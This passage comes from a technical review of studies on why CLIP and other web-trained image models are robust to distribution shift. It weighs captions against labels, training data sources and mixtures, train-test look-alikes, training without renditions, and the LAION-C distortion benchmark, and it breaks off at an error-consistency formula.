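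Nobody outside OpenAI can run the full two-reference test on CLIP, because it requires a held-out sample of the training data and OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. The same obstacle applies to SigLIP 2 and to the Google models that used JFT-3B. The argument that CLIP's advantage would also shrink under a second reference is based on CLIP's similarity to the models trained on YFCC and LAION.

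## What caused CLIP's gain?

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so we can't tell from its scores alone which change raised it above the baseline. The network architecture is an unlikely cause, since both ResNets and vision transformers showed the effect. Fang and colleagues list five other candidates: the size of the training set, the training distribution, language in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ran experiments on four of these and relied on earlier work to rule out size. They measured robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy alone, so they were asking what caused the gain on that measure.

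### Captions against labels on the same pictures

Testing the effect of language requires pictures that have both a caption and a class label. ImageNet's usual release has only labels, but many of its pictures came from Flickr, and an older release lists their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used those addresses to build ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures with their Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. The text contains the class name for 94% of these pictures.

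The team then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder both with the CLIP method on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. Training on subsets of the pictures gave models with a range of accuracies.

| Training text | Share of pictures | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels | 20% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
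| captions | 60% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Training on captions with the CLIP method took three times as many pictures as training on labels to reach about 23% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the two models have almost the same average over the four shifted sets, 8.3% with labels and 8.5% with captions. The caption models do somewhat better on ObjectNet and somewhat worse on sketches. Both kinds follow roughly the same trend, far below that of OpenAI's models.

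Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so the team also started from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP model, which had learned from 400 million captions. Keeping that encoder fixed and training only a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 38.3%, but did not increase effective robustness.

In another variant, every caption followed a fixed template, such as "A photo of a tortoise". The model reached 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 48.7% from training on labels, and again showed no gain in robustness. So with label-like captions, the CLIP method behaved much like ordinary classification.

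### Web pictures without a language model

Fang and colleagues also ran the converse experiment, which kept the web pictures and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, the captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Their alternative to CLIP had two steps:

1. Train an image encoder on all the pictures without their captions. The method, SimCLR, is also contrastive, but it matches two altered copies of the same picture instead of a picture and its text.
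2. Label pictures by searching their titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, much as Shi and colleagues did with tags, and fine-tune the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.

The search labelled about 1.7 million pictures, or 11% of the collection. The labels were crude, and class sizes ranged from one picture to 280,351. Sampling every class equally often was essential, and in an early version it raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%.

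| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model is slightly less accurate on both measures, and its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. The gain therefore does not require a text encoder. Language still has a role, because the labels came from people's captions. Fang and colleagues call this an indirect effect, in which captions let researchers train on varied pictures that nobody has labelled by hand.

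### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The team tested over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They replaced the usual sentences with bare class names or random words, used between 1 and 80 templates, and took class names from different lists with up to four synonyms each. The choice of words changed accuracy considerably. Some choices also raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses would have the same effect.

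The contrastive loss was easier to test because researchers had already used contrastive methods on ImageNet pictures without text. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV differ considerably, but models trained with them on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

Only MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, gave more effective robustness than the contrastive methods, though much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave the reason an open question. The result is a small exception to their conclusion, because MAE changed the training method but kept ImageNet's images.

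### Can the size of the dataset be ruled out?

In the earlier subsampling experiments, more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it. By that reasoning, models trained on YFCC-15M and ImageNet-Captions fall on different lines because the datasets differ in content, not because YFCC-15M is 32 times as large.

Those experiments covered datasets of about a million pictures or fewer, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million. Rare content could make a difference at that scale. If one web picture in a thousand is a drawing, and the drawings are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, then a sample of a million pictures has one drawing per class and a sample of 400 million has 400. Both samples come from the same distribution, but only the larger one might contain enough drawings to learn from.

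Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) give some evidence that the argument holds at web scale. They cite the OpenCLIP team's report that its models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's. They also found that training on 30 million pairs from two web sources gave nearly the same trend as training on 15 million from the same two. Shi and colleagues' two-reference baseline also carried over fairly well from small web datasets to LAION-400M, though least well on ImageNet-R, where rare content would matter most. Dataset size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but it may contribute to the gain on drawings and other renditions.

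The conclusion is different for models fine-tuned after pretraining. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) varied the pretraining data and measured robustness mainly on pictures from wildlife cameras. The amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on robustness. Using a quarter of the classes with four times as many pictures in each made no difference.

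Both findings can be true. A fine-tuned model learns from its target data and from other data, and a larger pretraining set changes the balance between them, much as the extra examples did in Miller and colleagues' simulation. A zero-shot model has only one training distribution, so a larger sample from it leaves the balance unchanged.

### Each web source has its own line

If the training distribution matters most, models trained on different web sources should fall on different lines. Fang and colleagues had compared only two sources, so Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six, always with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

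| Source | Pairs | Where the pictures come from |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr |
| LAION | 15 million | web pages in the Common Crawl archive |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | unspecified web pages |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | a stock photo site |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia |

On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line. On the other shifted sets the lines differed, and no source was best on every set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not necessarily do better than barely filtered sources.

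To test whether training on two sources combines their strengths, the team trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. On each shifted set, these models were less robust than models trained only on the better source for that set. They fell on a line between the lines of the two sources, and this line moved smoothly from one to the other as the team changed the mix in steps from all YFCC to all LAION.

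Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different data source, gave the same robustness trend as training a single model on a mixture of the two sources. This also worked with a third source, so dataset builders can estimate a mixture's robustness without training a model on it.

Nguyen and colleagues explain both results with a model similar to the Gaussian one of Miller and colleagues. There are again two classes, and a vector $\theta$ points from one to the other in the training data. In the ImageNet test and the shifted test, the corresponding vectors are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The numbers $\rho$, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ give the ratio of signal to noise in the three datasets, $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\xi$ the randomness that the training method adds. When $n$ and $d$ are both large,

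$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)=\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\frac{\rho_1\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}},$$

and the same formula with $\theta_2$ and $\rho_2$ gives the shifted accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives the slope of the line:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

The slope doesn't depend on the number of examples or the training method. Four times as many examples double both probits, which might move a model from accuracies of 69.1% and 63.7% to 84.1% and 75.8%, but the slope stays at 0.7. Changing the direction $\theta$ of the training data does change the slope.

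In a mixture, $\theta$ is the weighted average of the sources' vectors. Take two test sets with equal noise and vectors of length 1, so that the slope is simply $\theta_2\cdot\theta$ divided by $\theta_1\cdot\theta$. With invented numbers:

| Training data | $\theta_1\cdot\theta$ (ImageNet) | $\theta_2\cdot\theta$ (shifted) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| source A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| source B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
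| half of each | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The mixture's slope has to lie between the other two, because both its numerator and its denominator are averages.

The same theory is relevant to LAION, because its builders used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to filter web pictures and their text, removing every pair with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, filtering data with a more robust model gives a slope between that of the unfiltered data and that of the filtering model. Some of the robustness of LAION models may therefore come from OpenAI's CLIP and its private data. This remains a theoretical possibility, because the proof assumes that the unfiltered web data would have given a less robust model. Still, the filtering means that LAION is not a fully independent test of how web pictures affect robustness.

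### Do labels work better than captions?

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, object to drawing conclusions from models as weak as those trained on ImageNet-Captions, because a trend among models with 30% accuracy may not continue to 90%. To get accurate models from little data, they limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes and built JANuS, a collection of pictures from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, each with both a label and a caption.

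When models were trained on the same pictures, captions never gave an advantage over labels, and from about half a million pictures upwards the label-trained models were more robust. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled pictures did about as well on these classes as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, trained on 400 million, on both ordinary and shifted pictures. This result goes further than that of Fang and colleagues, who had found captions and labels roughly equal. However, Feuer and colleagues mostly use "robustness" to mean average accuracy on shifted sets, so part of the difference may be general accuracy. In their survey of more than 650 published models, the most robust caption-trained models had an advantage on the 100 classes. Caption-trained models may also have had an advantage with training sets above 400 million pictures, but there were few models to compare at that size.

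Their results for label-trained ResNet-50s also help to separate size from content:

| Training pictures | Approximate number | Accuracy, 100 ImageNet classes | Average over four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| the same plus OpenImages | 0.24 million | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, plus LAION | 0.48 million | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
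| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS plus more YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The content of the training data seems to matter more than its size, although Feuer and colleagues conclude that more data reliably improves robustness. Training on ten times as many ImageNet pictures added only 3.3 points on the shifted sets, while a model trained on JANuS scored 15 points above one trained on the same number of ImageNet pictures, despite lower ordinary accuracy. This comparison doesn't fully isolate content, because JANuS covers only the 100 tested classes and so has about ten times as many pictures of each.

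### When captions do help

Captions can improve a model in ways that effective robustness does not measure. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP training with SimCLR in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, using the same images, augmentations and image network for both. They then trained linear probes for a dozen other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, food and pets, and averaged their accuracies.

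| Training data | SimCLR, no text | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 pictures with careful captions | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| the same, choosing among five captions per picture | – | 61.3% |
| YFCC, 100,000 pictures | 55.5% | 34.7% |
| the same with one machine-written caption each | – | 54.8% |
| the same with ten machine-written captions each | – | 59.1% |
| YFCC, 500,000 pictures | 55.4% | 58.8% |

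Captions helped when they described the picture, when they used consistent wording, or when there were enough of them to make up for lacking these qualities. One COCO caption helped about as much as five from YFCC, whose users rarely describe what is visible in their photos. Captions did harm when they were poor and there were few pictures.

This result is consistent with the finding on ImageNet-Captions, because accuracy can improve on many tasks without changing the trend line. Santurkar and colleagues call the two studies complementary.

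For *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses only images, on the same 10 million web pictures. With linear probes, CLIP and DINO scored 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet, and 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2. Captions helped greatly with fine distinctions, as CLIP scored 74.7% at identifying car models and DINO 54.1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data governs robustness and language adds little to it. But the old trend line from Recht and colleagues predicts 52.8% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2 for these two models. Neither has any noticeable effective robustness there, so the experiment can't show whether captions or pictures caused CLIP's gain.

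At a larger scale, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that image-only models trained on the same web images as CLIP matched it on classic vision tasks and on answering questions about images. Those tests weren't designed to measure distribution shift either, but the results make it less likely that language adds something essential when the training images are the same.

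Captions may also help a model cope with uneven data. Web collections contain far more pictures of some classes than of others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that this imbalance affects CLIP less than ordinary classifiers, partly because each training step compares a picture only with the texts in its batch. In their experiments, a batch of 1,024 pairs included about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a rare class did not always compete with every common one. An ordinary classifier became similarly balanced when each step used a random subset of the classes. These results concern rare classes rather than shifted test sets, but they help explain how CLIP could learn from raw web data, whereas Fang and colleagues had to balance the classes by hand.

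### Does the network design matter after all?

Feuer and colleagues also argue that a network's design matters. They compared VGG-16, a network from 2014, with VOLO, a much newer transformer, both trained on ImageNet alone. On their versions of the shifted sets, VOLO scored 55% on sketches, against 25% for VGG-16, and 71% on ImageNet-A, against 20%. VOLO is also far more accurate on ImageNet, which accounts for some of the gap. But they report that some designs newer than Taori and colleagues' survey depart from the linear trend on some shifts, even without extra data.

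In their own experiments, however, no one family of networks did consistently better. When they trained from scratch on JANuS, a small vision transformer did worse than a ResNet-50 at every dataset size, but 60 of the 100 most robust published models were transformers.

In *CLIMP* (January 2026), Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which read their input in sequence and keep a running memory instead of comparing every part with every other. They trained all the models on the same 12 million image-text pairs, starting from image encoders already trained on ImageNet. They report that the better Mamba version averaged 35.2% over five shifted test sets, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer.

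The other Mamba version's lead came almost entirely from ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, where it scored 49.8% against the best transformer's 40.1%. On the remaining four sets, both averaged about 31.5%. Shabtay and colleagues also compare accuracies without matching models on ImageNet accuracy. Design may well matter on particular test sets, but these results are weak evidence that it could produce a gain like CLIP's.

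### What do robust models have in common inside?

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of robustness in the features of 39 models. These included CLIP models trained on web data, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

In many of the robust models, a few features had values far above the rest. The team measured this with kurtosis. For a picture with feature values $h_1,\dots,h_m$, whose mean is $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

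$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

averaged over the ImageNet test pictures. Normally distributed values give about 3. If one feature out of 512 had a large value and all the others were zero, the result would be about 510. The models without robustness stayed near 3, and only robust models had values far above it. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness.

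The team also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "street", "flower" or "swirly", a model's features could pick out. Web-trained CLIP models encoded many more than ordinary classifiers. Some CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions also encoded many more, yet these models have no effective robustness. Encoding many concepts therefore seems to come from language and doesn't by itself make a model robust.

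This is consistent with the argument that language didn't cause the gain, but it doesn't explain robustness. Some robust models lack the extreme features, and Crabbé and colleagues did not show that the features improve accuracy on images from shifted distributions. They suggest that large and varied training data may produce both the features and the robustness.

### Which property of the data?

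The evidence that the training distribution caused CLIP's gain is good because it comes from experiments that changed one thing at a time. Replacing labels with captions for the same pictures had little effect on the robustness trend, while replacing the pictures and keeping the same training method changed it on most test sets. No one has repeated both experiments with 400 million pictures, and OpenAI's training set is private, so the conclusion about the original CLIP still relies on smaller models that behave like it.

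"The data" is still a broad answer. Fang and colleagues credit a "more diverse" training distribution, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity separately. The mixing experiments count against the simple idea that more diversity always improves robustness, since adding a second source made the data more varied but the models less robust than training on the better source alone. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) also says it is unclear which aspects of the distribution drive the gains.

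In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did vary the content. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions plus different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, keeping the total size comparable. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
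|---|---|
| almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| photographs and all the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| all styles, with sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| all styles, with sketches only of classes that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| all styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings and clip art improved accuracy on sketches even when the model had seen no sketches from the added collection. Adding sketches of other classes did not help if those classes were possible answers in the test, probably because the model learned to associate the sketch style with those classes. Not every style helped, and some slightly lowered accuracy.

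In one experiment, a model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen in doodle form, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Its internal processing of doodles also had less in common with its processing of other styles. Variety of styles seems to help only when the model can use the same features for the new style as for the old ones.

Ordinary classifiers also became more robust when trained on more styles, which is further evidence that the images caused the gain. But the CLIP models were consistently more robust, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions are the reason. Language may therefore make a modest contribution that the ImageNet-Captions experiment did not detect.

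A greater variety of styles can't explain the whole gain, because the original CLIP was also well above the old line on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs. Models trained on any of the six web sources fell on the same line on that set, so the relevant property must be one the sources share. It may be the absence of patterns peculiar to ImageNet's own training pictures. The experiments do not separate this explanation from a benefit of the web pictures themselves.

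## Were the shifted test sets new to web-trained models?

ImageNet-Sketch tests a model on an unfamiliar kind of picture only if the model has not trained on sketches. ImageNet classifiers trained on very few, but CLIP presumably trained on a great many, so its high scores may partly reflect familiarity with sketches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that any model trained on a broad mixture of data can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

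How much this matters depends on what the training data contain. Suppose a test set includes a pencil sketch of a tortoise. If the training data include the same sketch, the model can repeat an answer it has learned. The training data might instead include a different sketch of a tortoise in a similar pose, or no tortoise sketches but thousands of sketches of teapots and boats. In that last case, nothing in training links pencil lines to tortoises, but the model has learned how drawings in general relate to the things they show.

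### CLIP's own checks

CLIP's developers looked for duplicates of the pictures in 35 evaluation datasets. They ran a duplicate detector on each dataset, inspected the matches by eye and set a separate similarity threshold for each dataset. They then compared one CLIP model's accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy on the "clean" part, meaning the pictures without a match. If a share $q$ of the pictures has a duplicate in the training data, the difference is

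$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}=q\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{duplicated}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}),$$

so a small share of duplicates can't change the score much, even if the model gets every one of them right.

The median overlap with the training data was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine datasets had none. The duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird pictures with an overlap of 12.1%, so the model was about five points more accurate on the duplicated pictures than on the others. Country211, a test of naming the country where a photo was taken, had an overlap of 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of the duplicated photos often did not mention the location, so training on them helped little.

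The developers could not check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million pictures. Duplicated pictures may also be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to the duplication. In one video dataset, for example, many of the matches were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on them appeared to be 20 points lower.

CLIP's result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, concerns the opposite case, a test with hardly any similar pictures in the training data. CLIP read digitally rendered text well, and such text is common on the web. But on MNIST it reached only 88%, less than a simple linear classifier that uses the raw pixels. The comparison is a little unfair, since the simple classifier learned from labelled MNIST digits and CLIP did not. CLIP's developers searched its training data for near-duplicates and for pictures with similar content, and found almost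 nothing that resembled MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". In their view, it tries to avoid the problem by training on such varied data that every test will be familiar, an assumption they called naive.

### How close is the web to the test sets?

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so later studies searched LAION-400M instead. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine similarity of the feature vectors that a CLIP model computes for them. Counting very close matches as near-duplicates gives these shares:

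| Test set | Near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.67% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35% | 0.99% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 |

A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches and about 49% of all the sketches. By the formula above, the duplicates add less than one percentage point to its ImageNet-Sketch score.

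Look-alikes are far more common than duplicates. The model correctly classified 35% of sketches without a similar counterpart in LAION, and its accuracy rose the closer a sketch was to its nearest LAION picture. This correlation alone doesn't show that look-alikes improve accuracy, because common objects have more look-alikes and may be easier for other reasons.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore trained new models after removing 50, 100 or 150 million pictures from LAION-200M, a version of the dataset without repeated pictures, beginning with those most similar to a test set. Accuracy on that test set fell much faster than when they removed pictures at random. Removing the least similar pictures lowered accuracy only slightly at first. A model trained on the 100 million pictures closest to six ImageNet test sets averaged 50.7% accuracy on them, the same as a model trained on all 200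 million.

The training pictures most similar to the test sets helped specifically on tests like ImageNet's. Removing them sometimes raised accuracy on MNIST and on a set of photographed house numbers, so they were not simply better training material for any task.

### Training without look-alikes

Removing 50 million pictures or more takes out much more than look-alikes, so the main experiment was more selective. For a test picture $t$ and a training set $\mathcal D$, let

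$$s_{\mathcal D}(t)=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}s(t,x)$$

be the similarity of $t$ to its nearest training picture. The team computed this value for ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer to $t$ than that, for any $t$ in the test set. If the nearest ImageNet picture to a tortoise sketch has a similarity of 0.55, a LAION picture at 0.56 goes and one at 0.54 stays. The team also added ImageNet's own training pictures, with captions such as "a photo of a tortoise". Every test picture was then exactly as far from the new training set as from ImageNet.

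| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| without look-alikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
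| without look-alikes of any of the six | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier that scores 68.3% on ImageNet should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained without look-alikes of the sketches scored 44.8%, about 31 points more. With the look-alikes in the training data, the lead was about 36 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that look-alikes contribute to CLIP's performance but can't be the main reason for it.

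LAION's images are about as close to the photographs in ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet as ImageNet's are, so there were few look-alikes to remove. CLIP's gain on these test sets therefore can't come from look-alikes.

The procedure matches how close the nearest training picture is, but not how many training pictures are nearly that close. For ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million LAION pictures had at least 90% of the maximum similarity allowed, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet's training set. The team expected these pictures to strongly influence CLIP's performance. The team also could not guarantee that its similarity measure caught every look-alike, although features from a much larger CLIP model ranked the pictures in much the same way.

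Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unseen style. To do that, they would have had to remove every sketch from LAION, and they were unsure what counts as a sketch. A tattoo might, for example, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

### Training without drawings

Several of the same researchers later drew that boundary in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION-200M, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted into a group belonged there.

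At least 7.9% of the pictures in LAION-200M, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The dataset that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had pruned for all six test sets still contained more than 11 million renditions.

The sorting produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million pictures and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The test sets needed sorting too, because at least 5% of the pictures in ImageNet-R and in several others were of the wrong kind. The table gives accuracies on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models each trained on 57 million pictures. The renditions column gives the average accuracy over seven test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

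| Training data | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| the same, with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| the same, with 16 million replaced | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The proportion lost was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so the loss is unlikely to disappear with somewhat larger sets. The 17.8% accuracy may even be too high, because with a sorting precision of 98%, LAION-Natural could contain about a million misplaced pictures.

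Effective robustness follows the same pattern. On renditions, the models trained on LAION-Natural fell to about the level of ImageNet classifiers. On the shifted photographs of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, they had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Even models trained only on renditions had similar effective robustness on these photographs.

The paper concludes that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalization to new kinds of data. This is well supported for drawings and other renditions, but it doesn't follow for photographs, where CLIP kept its whole gain. LAION-Natural may still contain photographs with the odd angles and household backgrounds of ObjectNet, but nobody has removed those to see whether the gain shrinks.

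The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of photographs.

### How can both results be right?

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* presents its result as a direct challenge to the pruning study, but the two sets of measurements are compatible because the experiments removed different pictures. Pruning removed drawings that closely resembled a test drawing and left millions of others, while sorting by style removed nearly all drawings. Together, the results suggest that CLIP has to train on drawings to do well on them, but that the training drawings don't have to closely match the test. The later study does undermine the earlier suggestion that a large and varied dataset had taught CLIP features general enough to explain its score on sketches.

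The pruned data could still include sketches of tortoises, as long as they did not look too much like the test sketches, so the experiment can't show whether sketches of other objects would have been enough. The controlled experiments by Kempf and colleagues suggest that sketches of other objects, combined with photographs of the tested ones, would have helped only partly. Models in those experiments did clearly better on sketches when their training data included sketches of the tested classes. The same was true of clip art, where the difference was 9 points.

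The number of examples matters as well. Udandarao (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, reports that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises linearly while the concept's frequency in the training data grows exponentially. If $n$ is the number of training examples of a concept, then roughly

$$\mathrm{acc}\approx a+b\log_{10}n,$$

so going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds as many points as going from 100,000 to a million. On this account, there is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar concepts, and "zero-shot" accuracy depends heavily on how much the model has already seen.

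### Pictures that are rare even on the web

LAION-Natural makes drawings unfamiliar again by changing the training data. Another approach is to keep the training data and test on pictures that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *LAION-C* because ImageNet-C no longer seemed suitable for web-trained models. ImageNet-C's noise, blur and compression errors are common in web pictures, and a simple search of LAION turned up examples.

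LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures, for a total of 11,400. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had two seconds to choose a class. The practice rounds used different distortions so that people wouldn't get used to the test distortions beforehand.

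The table gives average accuracies over the five strengths. Random guessing would give about 6%. EVA-02 and EVA-G are large transformers. "CLIP" is OpenAI's image encoder after further training on ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-02 | EVA-G | CLIP | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 58.0% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
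| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture | 55.3% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 49.8% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched: parts of the picture and its colours shift sideways | 78.7% | 78.2% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become brighter or darker in turn | 63.4% | 93.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the picture | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
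| Stickers: small patches of other pictures cover it | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 22.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 55.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

The best models beat the best person on average, and the average person scored 47.0%. Their lead over the best person comes almost entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that hide the object. On the other three, EVA-02 averages 63.3% and the best person averages 64.0%.

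Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two collections' features, and found that LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Models also score high on ImageNet-C and much lower on LAION-C. Neither result is decisive, because a stronger distortion would produce both even if it were common on the web, and LAION-C's stickers hide about 92% of the object at the highest strength. A better argument for unfamiliarity is that few people would have reason to make and upload such pictures. It is still safer to call them rare than new, since photo mosaics and glitch art do exist.

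The distorted pictures still contain enough information for a model to learn from. Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The low scores are therefore at least partly because the distortions were unfamiliar.

A model's training procedure can also make a distortion familiar even when its training pictures do not. The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden regions of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps them recognize partly covered objects. The high scores may also come from models using whatever background remains visible.

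To test whether models and people fail on the same pictures, the team used error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

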